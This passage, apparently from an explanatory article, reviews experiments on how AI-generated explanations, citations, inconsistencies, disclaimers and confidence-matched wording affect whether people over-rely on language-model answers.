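Both groups match the panel 73 times, but the second rejects seven more good proposals. For an organisation looking for unusual ideas, that may be worse than spending time on seven weak ones. But in fraud detection, the extra caution might be worthwhile.

The panel could have been wrong about which proposals would eventually succeed, since even good experts can misjudge an early idea. It had four experts, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, by the consultancy Okoone. Okoone also reports that evaluators' decisions matched GPT-4's about 75% of the time in both AI conditions, compared with 54% for evaluators who never saw its recommendation. If those figures are right, the recommendation itself had most of the influence, and the reasons mainly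 changed which recommendations people followed.

According to TECHNIS's summary, the harm arises because evaluators read persuasive text instead of checking the proposal themselves. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the researchers' term for the result, an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand a decision because they have read a convincing account of it.

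Mouse-click data give some support to this idea. Evaluators who engaged more with recommendations to reject on objective grounds overruled them more often, especially when reasons were available. However, people who already doubted a recommendation may have clicked more because they were looking for grounds to overrule it.

### Sources and visible contradictions

In a preregistered experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies.

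An inconsistency is useful because readers can notice it without knowing the subject. If an explanation gives a river's length as 900 kilometres in one sentence and 1,200 in another, at least one figure must be wrong. But a model can be wrong without contradicting itself, and readers may take a consistent explanation as a sign that the answer is right.

Sources help only if people use them to check the answer. In the experiment with physicians described earlier, people kept far fewer of their own right answers when wrong advice came with a citation, perhaps because they treated the citation as proof. The two experiments differed in many other ways, but together they suggest that designers should measure whether users open and read the sources, as well as whether they like having them.

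### Arguments for both sides

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge whether factual claims were true. People who read a language model's explanations were about as accurate as people who read passages from a search system, and they worked faster. But they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Another remedy for this over-reliance is to have the model argue against its own answer.

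The researchers then showed people one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false. This reduced overreliance, but people were not significantly more accurate than those who read the retrieved passages. Giving people both the passages and the explanations was no better than the passages alone. A language model can write a plausible case for either side, so the reader still needs evidence to decide between them.

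The 2026 logic experiment is more encouraging because its successful explanations covered every answer. The question itself also gave readers everything they needed to judge the arguments, whereas someone checking a factual claim usually needs outside information. Okoone reports that the researchers who ran the proposal experiment also suggest testing reasons for acceptance alongside reasons for rejection.

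### Warnings and expressions of doubt

Warnings may also help. In a 2025 comparison by Bo and colleagues, as summarised by Marusich and colleagues, disclaimers that stayed on screen tended to improve appropriate reliance. Other designs reduced overreliance but made people take longer to decide.

A disclaimer is the same for every answer, so it can't show which answers to doubt. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) instead changed the wording of explanations to match the model's confidence. With the model's usual explanations, people overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the wording expressed the model's uncertainty, people's confidence came closer to its real accuracy, and they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This remedy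 depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, but ChatGPT often wasn't less confident in its wrong answers to the logic problems.
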